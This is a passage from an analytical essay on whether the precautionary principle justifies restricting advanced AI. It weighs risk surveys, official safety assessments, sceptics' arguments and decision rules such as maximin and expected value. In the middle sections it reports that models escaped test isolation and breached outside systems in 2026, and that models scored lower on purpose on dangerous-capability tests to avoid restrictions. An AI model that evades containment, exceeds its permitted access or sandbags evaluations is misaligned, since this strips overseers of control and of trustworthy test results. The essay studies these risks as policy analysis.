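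The second point is sound. A loss of control that killed a million people would be worth great effort to prevent, and that reasoning involves no infinities. The first point is less secure because it depends on how reliable the 5 percent figure is. It is also hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody can determine the likelihood. Both can be true only if people know roughly that the probability is not negligible, without knowing what it is.

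The plausibility threshold is a better defence and needs no survey. The mugger has no evidence, and promising a larger reward does not give him any. If a danger must pass a test of evidence before its stakes count, making an imagined disaster larger does not strengthen the case for precaution. Bengio appeals to such evidence when he cites the scientific literature on how AI systems come to have harmful goals. It is still hard to decide where the threshold lies, and someone who sets it high enough can exclude superintelligence.

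### Estimates of the likelihood

In an earlier blog post, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, broke the problem into four probabilities, all of which assume that society and its regulations do not change much:

- *P*<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- *P*<sub>B</sub>: given A, someone instructs such a system to do something catastrophic.
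- *P*<sub>C</sub>: given A, someone's instructions make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *P*<sub>D</sub>: given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then *P*<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>). If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens.

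Suppose that *P*<sub>A</sub> is 50 percent, *P*<sub>B</sub> is 10 percent and *P*<sub>C</sub> is 20 percent. The risk is then 7 percent if defences would work half the time, 1.4 percent if they would work nine times out of ten, and about one in 7,000 if they would work 999 times out of 1,000. No society has ever had to defend itself against a superhuman AI, so there are no data to choose between these values. The formula is useful for locating a disagreement, but there is good support for the second premise in the fact that the result can vary several hundredfold with the chance that defences work, which nobody knows.

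Surveys offer opinion in place of the missing data. Bengio's 5 percent comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. In late 2023 they contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent.

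Other respondents answered a narrower question about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. An outcome with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome with any cause, so the wording seems to have affected the answers as much as the researchers' knowledge did. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

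In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting political and economic events, for a forecasting tournament. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. Even the lower figure, about one in 260, is far above the limit that Price takes from aviation.

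In a smaller study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to learn why they disagreed. He found that 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals have the same reasons to keep running and gain resources. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some of their scepticism may therefore come from not knowing the argument, although people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

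### The official assessments of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which closely matches the first two premises. It finds that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would let them cause loss of control. Agents still failed on long tasks, although the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computers.

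These reassuring findings are already dated. The report's test results on self-copying come from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Leading models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on a test of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result on a safety test is weaker evidence if the system might have behaved differently because it was being tested.

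The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members come from all regions, issued its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel finds that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow their instructions. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need evidence before making important decisions but may get it too late to act. In 1991, Robert van Lierop made the same point about rising seas.

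The Singapore Consensus stated in August that current abilities were still insufficient for loss of control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute document shows that this judgement came from the *International AI Safety Report*, so it is not independent confirmation. The other assessments are not fully independent of each other, or of the argument they appear to support, because Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Many people with different views worked on both, and the UN panel describes its text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. A sceptic could still reasonably ask for an assessment under different leadership.

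### Agents that entered outside systems

Three weeks after the UN panel reported, OpenAI disclosed an incident directly relevant to these judgements. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also communicated through channels they had no permission to use. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened.

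The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests meant to run in isolated, fictional environments. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a misconfigured test had given the models this access, so they did not have to break out as OpenAI's had. The three models behaved differently from each other once there was evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but not the monitoring it applies to released products. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

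Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI was not reliably directing its models for a week, because it did not know what they had done. Neither case meets the stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Both look like deviations, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

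The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three things that loss of control would require. The incidents provide some evidence about each.

| Factor | What the July 2026 disclosures add | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to undermine control | Models got past real isolation controls and entered outside systems | Whether models could keep operating while people tried to stop them |
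| Tendency to use it | OpenAI's models took actions that went against the goals of their tasks | How far the models would do this outside a hacking test, with full safeguards |
| Surroundings that allow it | Two leading companies failed to isolate dangerous tests | Whether better isolation and monitoring would have been enough |

The third row matters most for the dispute about likelihood. People often think loss of control is implausible because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Monitoring did not do so at OpenAI in July 2026, and Anthropic's systems had hacked three outside companies undetected earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). Both companies have more experience of the problem than most. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a system would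 seek to survive or take power, because the companies had asked the models to hack something, and hacking the wrong target is different from pursuing a long-term plan against people's wishes.

A sceptic can also read the episode as ordinary engineering. Companies made mistakes, found them, told the victims and changed their procedures, much as airlines do after a near miss. That reading is fair for failures of this size, which people survive and can learn from, but the same process may not prevent a first failure that is too large to correct.

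### Three sceptical arguments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways of estimating a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physical laws to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that a good record on everyday forecasts shows little about skill with very rare events. If the true chance of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says one in a hundred, the event will almost certainly not happen, and the forecaster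 will score only slightly worse than if they had given the right number.

This is a strong objection to any policy that rests on the 5 percent figure, and the effect of question wording in Grace's survey supports it. Bengio largely agrees, comparing such polls to economists' long-term predictions and saying that they are a useful signal but cannot be the only basis for policy. Yet the objection does not weaken his 2025 argument, because its second premise is that nobody knows the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to that premise but reject the third. They want governments to prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low, and to avoid restrictions that make sense only if it is high.

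The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. If this is right, research is valuable and a permanent ban is hard to justify. But many risks that later proved real were once speculative in the same sense, including the effect of chlorofluorocarbons on the ozone layer in the early 1970s. The essay's disagreement with Bengio is mostly about how much to restrict AI while the research continues.

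Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, bases his objection on how AI is designed. He does not believe today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the action that best meets its objectives. Engineers would build in some of these objectives, and the system could not change them. Safety rules built in this way would limit every action. He also argues that a desire to dominate evolved in social animals, and that machines will not have one unless somebody builds it in. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by improving them over many years.

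The point about domination is correct but does not answer Bengio's argument, in which a system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal. The proposal about design is more important, because loss of control could be unlikely if people can build very capable systems with limits that hold. Bengio replies that somebody still has to write down what the system must not do. If a goal is hard to reach within the rules, a system that searches for the best solution will tend to find actions that satisfy the wording of the rules but not their purpose, as corporate lawyers do with tax codes. LeCun's design would have to solve that problem too.

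LeCun's argument also depends on what companies choose to build. The leading companies are training language models to act as agents, an approach he considers a dead end. Bengio also proposes a different design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. The two men agree, more than they appear to in public, that control depends on the architecture. Bengio thinks people should have a safe architecture before they go further, while LeCun expects to arrive at one along the way.

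John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes regulation aimed at AI's existential threat partly because experts have reached no consensus that the threat is real. When the island states made their case in 1991, the IPCC had agreed that greenhouse gas emissions would warm the planet, but it could not yet rule out that the warming observed so far was largely natural. AI researchers have not reached that much agreement about loss of control.

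### How to count expert disagreement

No common version of the precautionary principle requires a consensus, so McGinnis's point does not defeat the argument for precaution. Rio's Principle 15 applies where there is a "lack of full scientific certainty", and disagreement among competent experts is one of the clearest signs of that. Such disagreement therefore cannot be a reason to do nothing. Requiring consensus would have kept the Broad Street pump in use during London's 1854 cholera outbreak, because most experts did not yet accept that water spread the disease.

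It also makes it hard for an outsider to treat the risk as zero. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the sceptics are right and there is no danger, and a 10 percent chance that the worried researchers are right and the risk is 10 percent. The minister's estimate of the risk should then be 1 percent. To get it down to one in 10 million, the minister would have to be almost completely certain that Bengio, Hinton and many of their colleagues were wrong. Price makes a similar point, arguing that the two sides do not carry equal burdens because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does much more harm than wrongly investigating one.

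But this kind of averaging gives the most influence to whoever names the largest number, which recreates the problem of Pascal's mugging. A handful of experts should not be able to set policy by making extreme predictions, and those who fear the harms of delay can make such predictions too. The reasons experts give are a better guide than how many experts take each side. If nearly all researchers who had studied the mechanism thought it rested on a mistake, loss of control would fail the plausibility test, even if a few others warned of it. Researchers have not reached that consensus. Experts disagree mainly about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them.

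When informed people disagree this much, a measure that is justified only if the pessimists are right needs more support than one that most of those people could accept, such as better isolation of dangerous tests.

Some of these disputes are easier to settle than others. Developers can use existing systems to check the prediction that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic count against it. But only a far more capable system could disprove the prediction that AI will never be capable enough to escape control, and that evidence might come too late to be useful.

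## Giving priority to the worst outcome

Bengio and colleagues start from the premise that precaution applies to extreme harms of unknown likelihood. This is a claim about rational choice, and decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, offers several ways to support it. The rule most often linked to precaution ranks options only by their worst outcomes, and it fits AI less well than some more moderate rules.

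### Expected value and maximin

The standard rule is to maximise expected value. The chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) gives the example of a student choosing between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 to the student, success as a musician is worth 10, and failure at either is worth 0. If the chance of success is 99 percent in law and 10 percent in music, law has an expected value of 0.99 and music has an expected value of 1, so the rule narrowly favours music. Economists usually call this quantity expected utility, because the numbers measure how much the student values each outcome, not how much money it brings.

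Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B, which seems right if you know nothing about the odds. But if A almost always paid and B almost always brought the slap, A might be the better choice, and maximin would still require B.

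### Harsanyi's objection

Maximin owes much of its fame to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people would use the rule to choose the basic rules of their society if they did not know their own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions.

Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a crash. Maximin therefore requires the New Yorker to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job. The same reasoning would stop anyone from crossing a street. He thought it irrational to let a very unlikely outcome decide everything.

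Rawls answered Harsanyi in 1974 that maximin was meant for large questions about society, not for small ones such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi pointed out that his own examples did not depend on scale. He had described a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients, and a government faces the same problem when it divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands. He also asked how many people a situation had to involve before different moral principles applied. Harsanyi's argument is stronger, so the size of the threat from AI does not by itself justify using maximin.

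A stronger reply is that Rawls had limited maximin to special circumstances, and the flight to Chicago is not one of them, because the traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected value gives much the same advice. If he is right, maximin is unnecessary whenever people have probabilities.

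Some economists think people always assign probabilities to events. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this would not show that the dogs know the odds. He also rejects the common complaint that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk, because people who make it assume that the chooser has probabilities and disregards them.

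Sunstein's defence works when people know nothing about how likely a terrible outcome is. It is much weaker when they know a little, for example that the chance is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. He calls this "bounded uncertainty" and accepts that regulators are usually in that position.

### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner turned Rawls's special circumstances into a version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions under which he would use maximin:

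1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

AI meets maximin's condition about probabilities fairly well, because estimates of the danger vary widely. But most people who make these estimates claim some knowledge of the probability, and their disagreement over a range is closer to bounded uncertainty than to the complete ignorance that best suits maximin.

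Human extinction and permanent disempowerment are clearly unacceptable outcomes. A damaging but reversible loss of control is less clearly unacceptable in Gardiner's sense, since governments already tolerate some risk of disaster to have chemical plants and dams.

A recoverable loss of control meets the condition that outcomes be realistic more clearly than extinction does. However, Sunstein observes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability, at least roughly. Applying the condition therefore requires a rough probability, even though the rule is supposed to work without probabilities.

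The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable. Sunstein doubts that climate change meets it, since drastic cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. He expects that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also deprive people of extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Even Druzin and colleagues describe AI's promise as immense. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, cites AI's contributions to developing vaccines and predicting how proteins fold. It concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the harms of AI or the loss of its benefits would be worse.

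One way to keep the condition is to reinterpret it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred argued in 2013 that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. In that sense, people would care little about the gains, however large they were. But this brings back Harsanyi's objection, because people accept tiny risks of death for ordinary benefits, and Aldred's reading implies that no risk of extinction is too small to worry about.

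A better defence is that precaution need not give up all the benefits of AI. A delay postpones them, and a ban limited to superintelligence would leave people free to use less capable systems in medicine and science. People would lose only the added benefit of having the most powerful systems soon rather than later or never. That loss is much smaller than the whole value of AI, but it is not small, because people who die of a disease during the delay cannot benefit from a cure that arrives later. The condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but a pause by one country guarantees very little if others carry on.

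Gardiner's version of maximin therefore does not clearly apply to AI. *There is no core to precaution* makes the broader criticism that no single decision rule can capture what precaution is, and supports it with the varied precautions people take in navigation.

### Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein is better known as a critic of the precautionary principle, which he thinks forbids every option if people take it literally. But in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), he proposed a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It applies when people cannot assign probabilities to a catastrophic risk. Regulators might then do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them.

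The following year, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gave two further reasons for precaution that apply even when probabilities are known. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may also delay without good reason when they would have to pay for precautions now and the benefits would come in the distant future. Both are reasons to apply expected value properly rather than replace it with another rule.

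By 2019, Sunstein was more guarded about the maximin rule. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2019), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He makes an exception where ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support eliminating the worst case anyway, either because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to matter at a low probability. He also allows for maximin where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, or where nobody can assign probabilities at all. But he warns that people who consider only the worst cases will overlook the "miracles" a new technology may offer, meaning extraordinarily large benefits with a low or unknown probability.

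The 2024 paper applies this reasoning to AI and relaxes Gardiner's condition about gains. Regulators would hardly need a principle to justify spending a dollar to remove a catastrophic danger. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by eliminating it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly, even without probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, but a ban would be foolish because the possible loss is so small compared with the possible gain. A ban would be sensible if the gain were small and the possible loss catastrophic.

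Advanced AI is a harder case for this approach because its potential benefits and harms are both enormous. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule settles such a case and that it requires judgement decision theory cannot supply. He still thinks strong protective measures against a real catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

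He also shows how maximin could exhaust a society's resources. A society might face many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If it spent whatever it took to eliminate even one catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the harms that were almost certain to occur. To avoid this, it would need at least a rough idea of which catastrophes were more likely.

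### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company proceed with a powerful AI system or make it delay. Proceeding yields 100 units of benefit, unless people lose control of the system, in which case the result is −10,000. The probability of losing control is *p*. Delay yields only 80, because the benefits arrive later, but it gives engineers time to improve their safeguards and so cuts the probability of disaster to *p*/2. The numbers are invented, and the expected values are:

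- **Proceed:** 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*
- **Delay:** 80(1 − *p*/2) − 10,000(*p*/2) = 80 − 5,040*p*

Delay has the higher expected value when 5,060*p* is more than 20, that is, when *p* is above about 0.4 percent (1 in 253). The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI is just below this threshold, and the AI specialists' median is well above it.

Maximin ranks the two options equally because both have a worst outcome of −10,000. Many real precautions produce such ties, since they make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, much as Rawls compared the second-worst-off people when the worst-off were equally badly off. The next-worst outcome is 100 for proceeding and 80 for delay, so a rule meant to promote caution would recommend proceeding even if *p* were 50 percent.

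Maximin does give an answer if the government can also impose a permanent ban that is certain to yield 0. It then picks the ban for any *p* above zero, including one in a billion, which is Harsanyi's objection again. Expected value gives different answers at different probabilities:

| Probability *p* | Proceed | Delay | Permanent ban | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 75.0 | 0 | Proceed |
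| 1% | −1.0 | 29.6 | 0 | Delay |
| 5% | −405.0 | −172.0 | 0 | Ban |

The ban overtakes delay at about 1.6 percent. But a ban that is certain to work is unrealistic. If there is any chance that somebody builds the system in secret, the ban's worst outcome is also −10,000, and maximin again does not determine a choice.

The government does not need an exact value of *p*. If it knows only that *p* lies between 1 and 5 percent, it knows that delay is better than proceeding, but not whether a ban would be better still. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis, which involves checking only whether the answer would change anywhere within the plausible range. It suits AI better than maximin because people's estimates may differ widely and still fall on the same side of a threshold.

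The result also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If delay cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, *p* would have to be above about 1.9 percent to justify it. If delay did not change the risk, or increased it by letting a less careful developer get ahead, it would never be worthwhile on these numbers. Supporters of a pause therefore have to estimate both how likely the disaster is and how much the pause would reduce that likelihood.

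Some economists have sought a cautious rule that needs no probabilities but counts lost benefits. One candidate is minimax regret, which Chisholm and Clarke defended in 1993, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For each way the world might turn out, the chooser calculates how much worse each option does than the best one. The rule picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Proceeding falls short by 10,080 if delay would have prevented a disaster, while delay falls short by only 20 if the system was safe, so the rule favours delay.

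But adding one scenario can reverse this answer. Suppose delay might let a careless rival finish first and cause the disaster, in a situation where proceeding would have been safe. Delay could then fall short by 10,100, slightly more than proceeding's 10,080, and the rule would switch to proceeding even if the new scenario were far less likely than the old one.

Precaution needs some judgement of likelihood, but it does not need a special rule that puts the worst outcome first. In the example, an ordinary expected-value calculation supports a costly delay when the chance of disaster is only 1 percent. A government could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's criticism of maximin and still have good reason to delay the system.

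### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Maximizing expected value may still mean accepting too much risk. A student might have a 99 percent chance of success in law and a 10 percent chance in music, where success would be worth ten times as much. Music has a slightly higher expected value, but the student has only one life and could reasonably prefer the safer career. Buchak argues that rational people can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. In one version, the student squares the probability of success, which lowers music's score from 1 to 0.1 and law's from 0.99 to about 0.98. Better outcomes still count, but they have to be much better to make up for the risk.

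Her climate example shows how this can change which policy someone chooses. An industrious policy has a 5 percent chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise yields 500. A precautionary policy has a 1 percent chance of the same disaster and otherwise yields 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected value, −25 against −100. But someone who gives the worst 5 percent of outcomes about 12 percent of the weight would prefer the precautionary policy. In the AI example, the same weighting would lower the probability needed to justify delay from about 0.4 percent to about 0.16 percent.

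Buchak argues that policymakers should weigh outcomes cautiously when they take risks for people whose attitudes to risk they do not know. A carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken should ask the passengers before driving them, but does not need their permission to repair the belts and arrive late. Future people cannot give permission, so she would assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The argument extends to AI, since most of the people a loss of control would harm have no say in what developers do.

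Buchak thinks there is a limit to how cautious a reasonable person can be. She tentatively suggests that it may be close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. Maximin is beyond that limit because it gives the better outcomes no weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) similarly argues that risk aversion justifies precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. On this view, people can have reason to be cautious even when they know the probabilities.

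### Repeated risks and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on how small risks accumulate. They call a loss from which nobody can recover "ruin", like that of a gambler who has no money left to bet. If people keep taking the same risk of ruin, however small, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. For example, someone who takes a 1 percent risk of death 100 times has a chance of survival of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent.

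Each decision can look reasonable by itself, and surviving the last one seems to justify the next. If companies trained ten AI systems a year and each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving the decade. A regulator who judged each system separately could approve all of them without noticing the total risk.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that the trials are independent. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved each time as engineers learned, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of trials would be about 98 percent. If the risk rose as the systems became more capable, the chance of survival would be much lower than 37 percent. A long run of safe systems is also evidence that the risk was lower than people feared, although it is weaker evidence about systems that are far more capable.

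Taleb and colleagues limit the principle to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because an accident would be local, and they include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread uncontrollably. The principle could therefore apply to an AI system that could copy itself across the internet, but probably not to one confined to a single factory. They also think that doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution. Greater uncertainty makes both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more likely, but the chance of an unexpected benefit cannot make up for the risk of extinction.

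Treating ruin as an infinite loss goes too far. The argument for doing so is that extinction lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But delay also carries some chance of extinction, if only because a rival might build the dangerous system. If the −10,000 in the worked example became minus infinity, both options would have an expected value of minus infinity for any *p* above zero, and comparing them would not show which is better. Even if the loss is finite, the argument about repeated risks shows that developers should add up the risk across all their systems, and that a risk worth taking once may not be worth taking every month.

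### The value of waiting to learn

Delay can also be worthwhile because people may learn something before they commit. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, a concept Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced in 1974. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it exists when outcomes are uncertain, people may be able to reduce that uncertainty later, and at least one option is irreversible. A government that leaves a rainforest standing can still log it next year, but once loggers have cleared it, nobody can restore it to its original state, even if biologists then discover that it was valuable.

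Suppose, in the worked example, that delay does nothing to make the system safer but gives researchers time to develop a test that reveals for certain whether it is dangerous. The government cancels the system and gets 0 if it is dangerous, and goes ahead and gets 80 if it is not. The expected value of waiting is then 80(1 − *p*), which is higher than that of proceeding immediately once *p* is above about 0.2 percent. At a probability of 0.3 percent, proceeding immediately is worth 69.7 and waiting is worth 79.8. The gain comes entirely from being able to cancel the system after learning that it is dangerous, and does not depend on any aversion to risk.

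A test that missed half of the dangerous systems would be worth less, and the threshold would rise to about 0.4 percent. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, the government would lose 20. Option value is therefore a reason to pause only if the pause includes a research programme. Option value also depends on whether researchers can learn enough from existing systems without building a more capable one.

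Governments can also use this reasoning to put off regulation. American guidance for federal agencies, in force from 2003 to 2023, suggested that an agency short of data might defer a decision until it had studied the problem further, though it warned that waiting has costs too. Sunstein points out that the same lack of data will probably prevent the agency from calculating those costs. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, because no later rule can recover every copy of a dangerous model that a company has already published for anyone to download.

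## The objection that precaution forbids every option

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle starts from the fact that delay can also do lasting harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle, taken literally, would forbid every option, because every option carries some risk. In his view, the principle therefore leads "in no direction at all", rather than in a bad one.

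### Sunstein's argument in steps

The version Sunstein attacks requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility. This is broader than a demand that one particular activity stop until someone shows it to be safe, because it applies to every risk, whatever its source. The argument, with nuclear power as an example, goes as follows:

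1. Nuclear power carries a possible risk of accidents, so regulators must restrict it.
2. The restriction carries risks too. A country with fewer nuclear plants may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.
3. The rule makes no exception for risks that come from regulation, so regulators must not impose the restriction.
4. Doing nothing leaves the risk of accidents in place, so regulators must not do nothing either.
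5. Every measure in between leaves some of one risk or creates some of the other, so the rule forbids all of them.

Defenders of the principle would most like to deny the second step, since many regulations seem to cost only money. Sunstein replies that large expenditures can also damage health by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to die younger. If he is right, hardly any regulation is free of risk. With AI, a halt could delay medical treatments, continuing could lead to loss of control, and a partial halt could carry some of both risks.

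Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do ask for certainty before acting. In a poll published in 1998, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that people should not take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

According to this objection, the strong version gives no guidance, yet many people think it does. Sunstein argues that they think so because they notice only some of the risks, and he names five habits of thought that lead them to overlook the rest. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from him.

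| Habit of thought | What people do | Possible effect on views of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Mind a loss more than they value an equal gain | They worry more about what AI might take away than about cures it might bring |
| Belief in a benevolent nature | Assume that danger comes mostly from human intervention | They accept deaths from disease more readily than deaths from a machine |
| Availability heuristic | Judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind | Films about rebellious machines make a takeover easy to picture |
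| Probability neglect | Look at how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is | They treat any mention of extinction as decisive |
| System neglect | Overlook the side effects of an intervention | They call for a pause without asking who would carry on |

Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* adds that politicians and interest groups exploit these habits. He had already given the example of European farmers, who invoked precaution against genetically modified crops partly to keep out American competitors.

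The list explains why people might fear the wrong things, but it does not show that they are wrong about AI. Some of the habits can also make people underestimate a risk. Nobody has experienced a serious loss of control, so the availability heuristic could just as easily lead people to dismiss it. Ethics Unwrapped points out that opponents of regulation often give more weight to profits they can see today than to a distant, hypothetical harm. System neglect is the most useful item for judging a pause because it is a specific mistake that people can check for.

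### Peterson's impossibility proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a purely logical objection, whereas Sunstein's relies on the fact that regulation creates risks. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) proves two theorems showing that a rule for avoiding fatal outcomes conflicts with basic conditions on rational choice, where "fatal" means bad enough to call for precaution. The proofs assume a decision-maker who has no numerical probabilities but can judge that one outcome is more likely than another.

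The first theorem concerns a rule that ranks options only by how likely they are to be fatal. If two pesticides are equally unlikely to kill anyone, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is more likely to produce a good harvest. But an option is surely better, other things being equal, if its bad outcomes, such as a poor harvest, are less likely. A defender of precaution can easily avoid this conflict by using the chance of a good harvest to break the tie.

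Peterson's second theorem blocks that escape by using a weaker rule. It tells people to prefer the option less likely to be fatal, but only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the danger is not negligible and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the three conditions that Peterson combines with it:

- **Dominance:** nobody should prefer an option to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
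- **Total order:** people can rank any two options, and their rankings do not go round in circles.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if an ordinary good result becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

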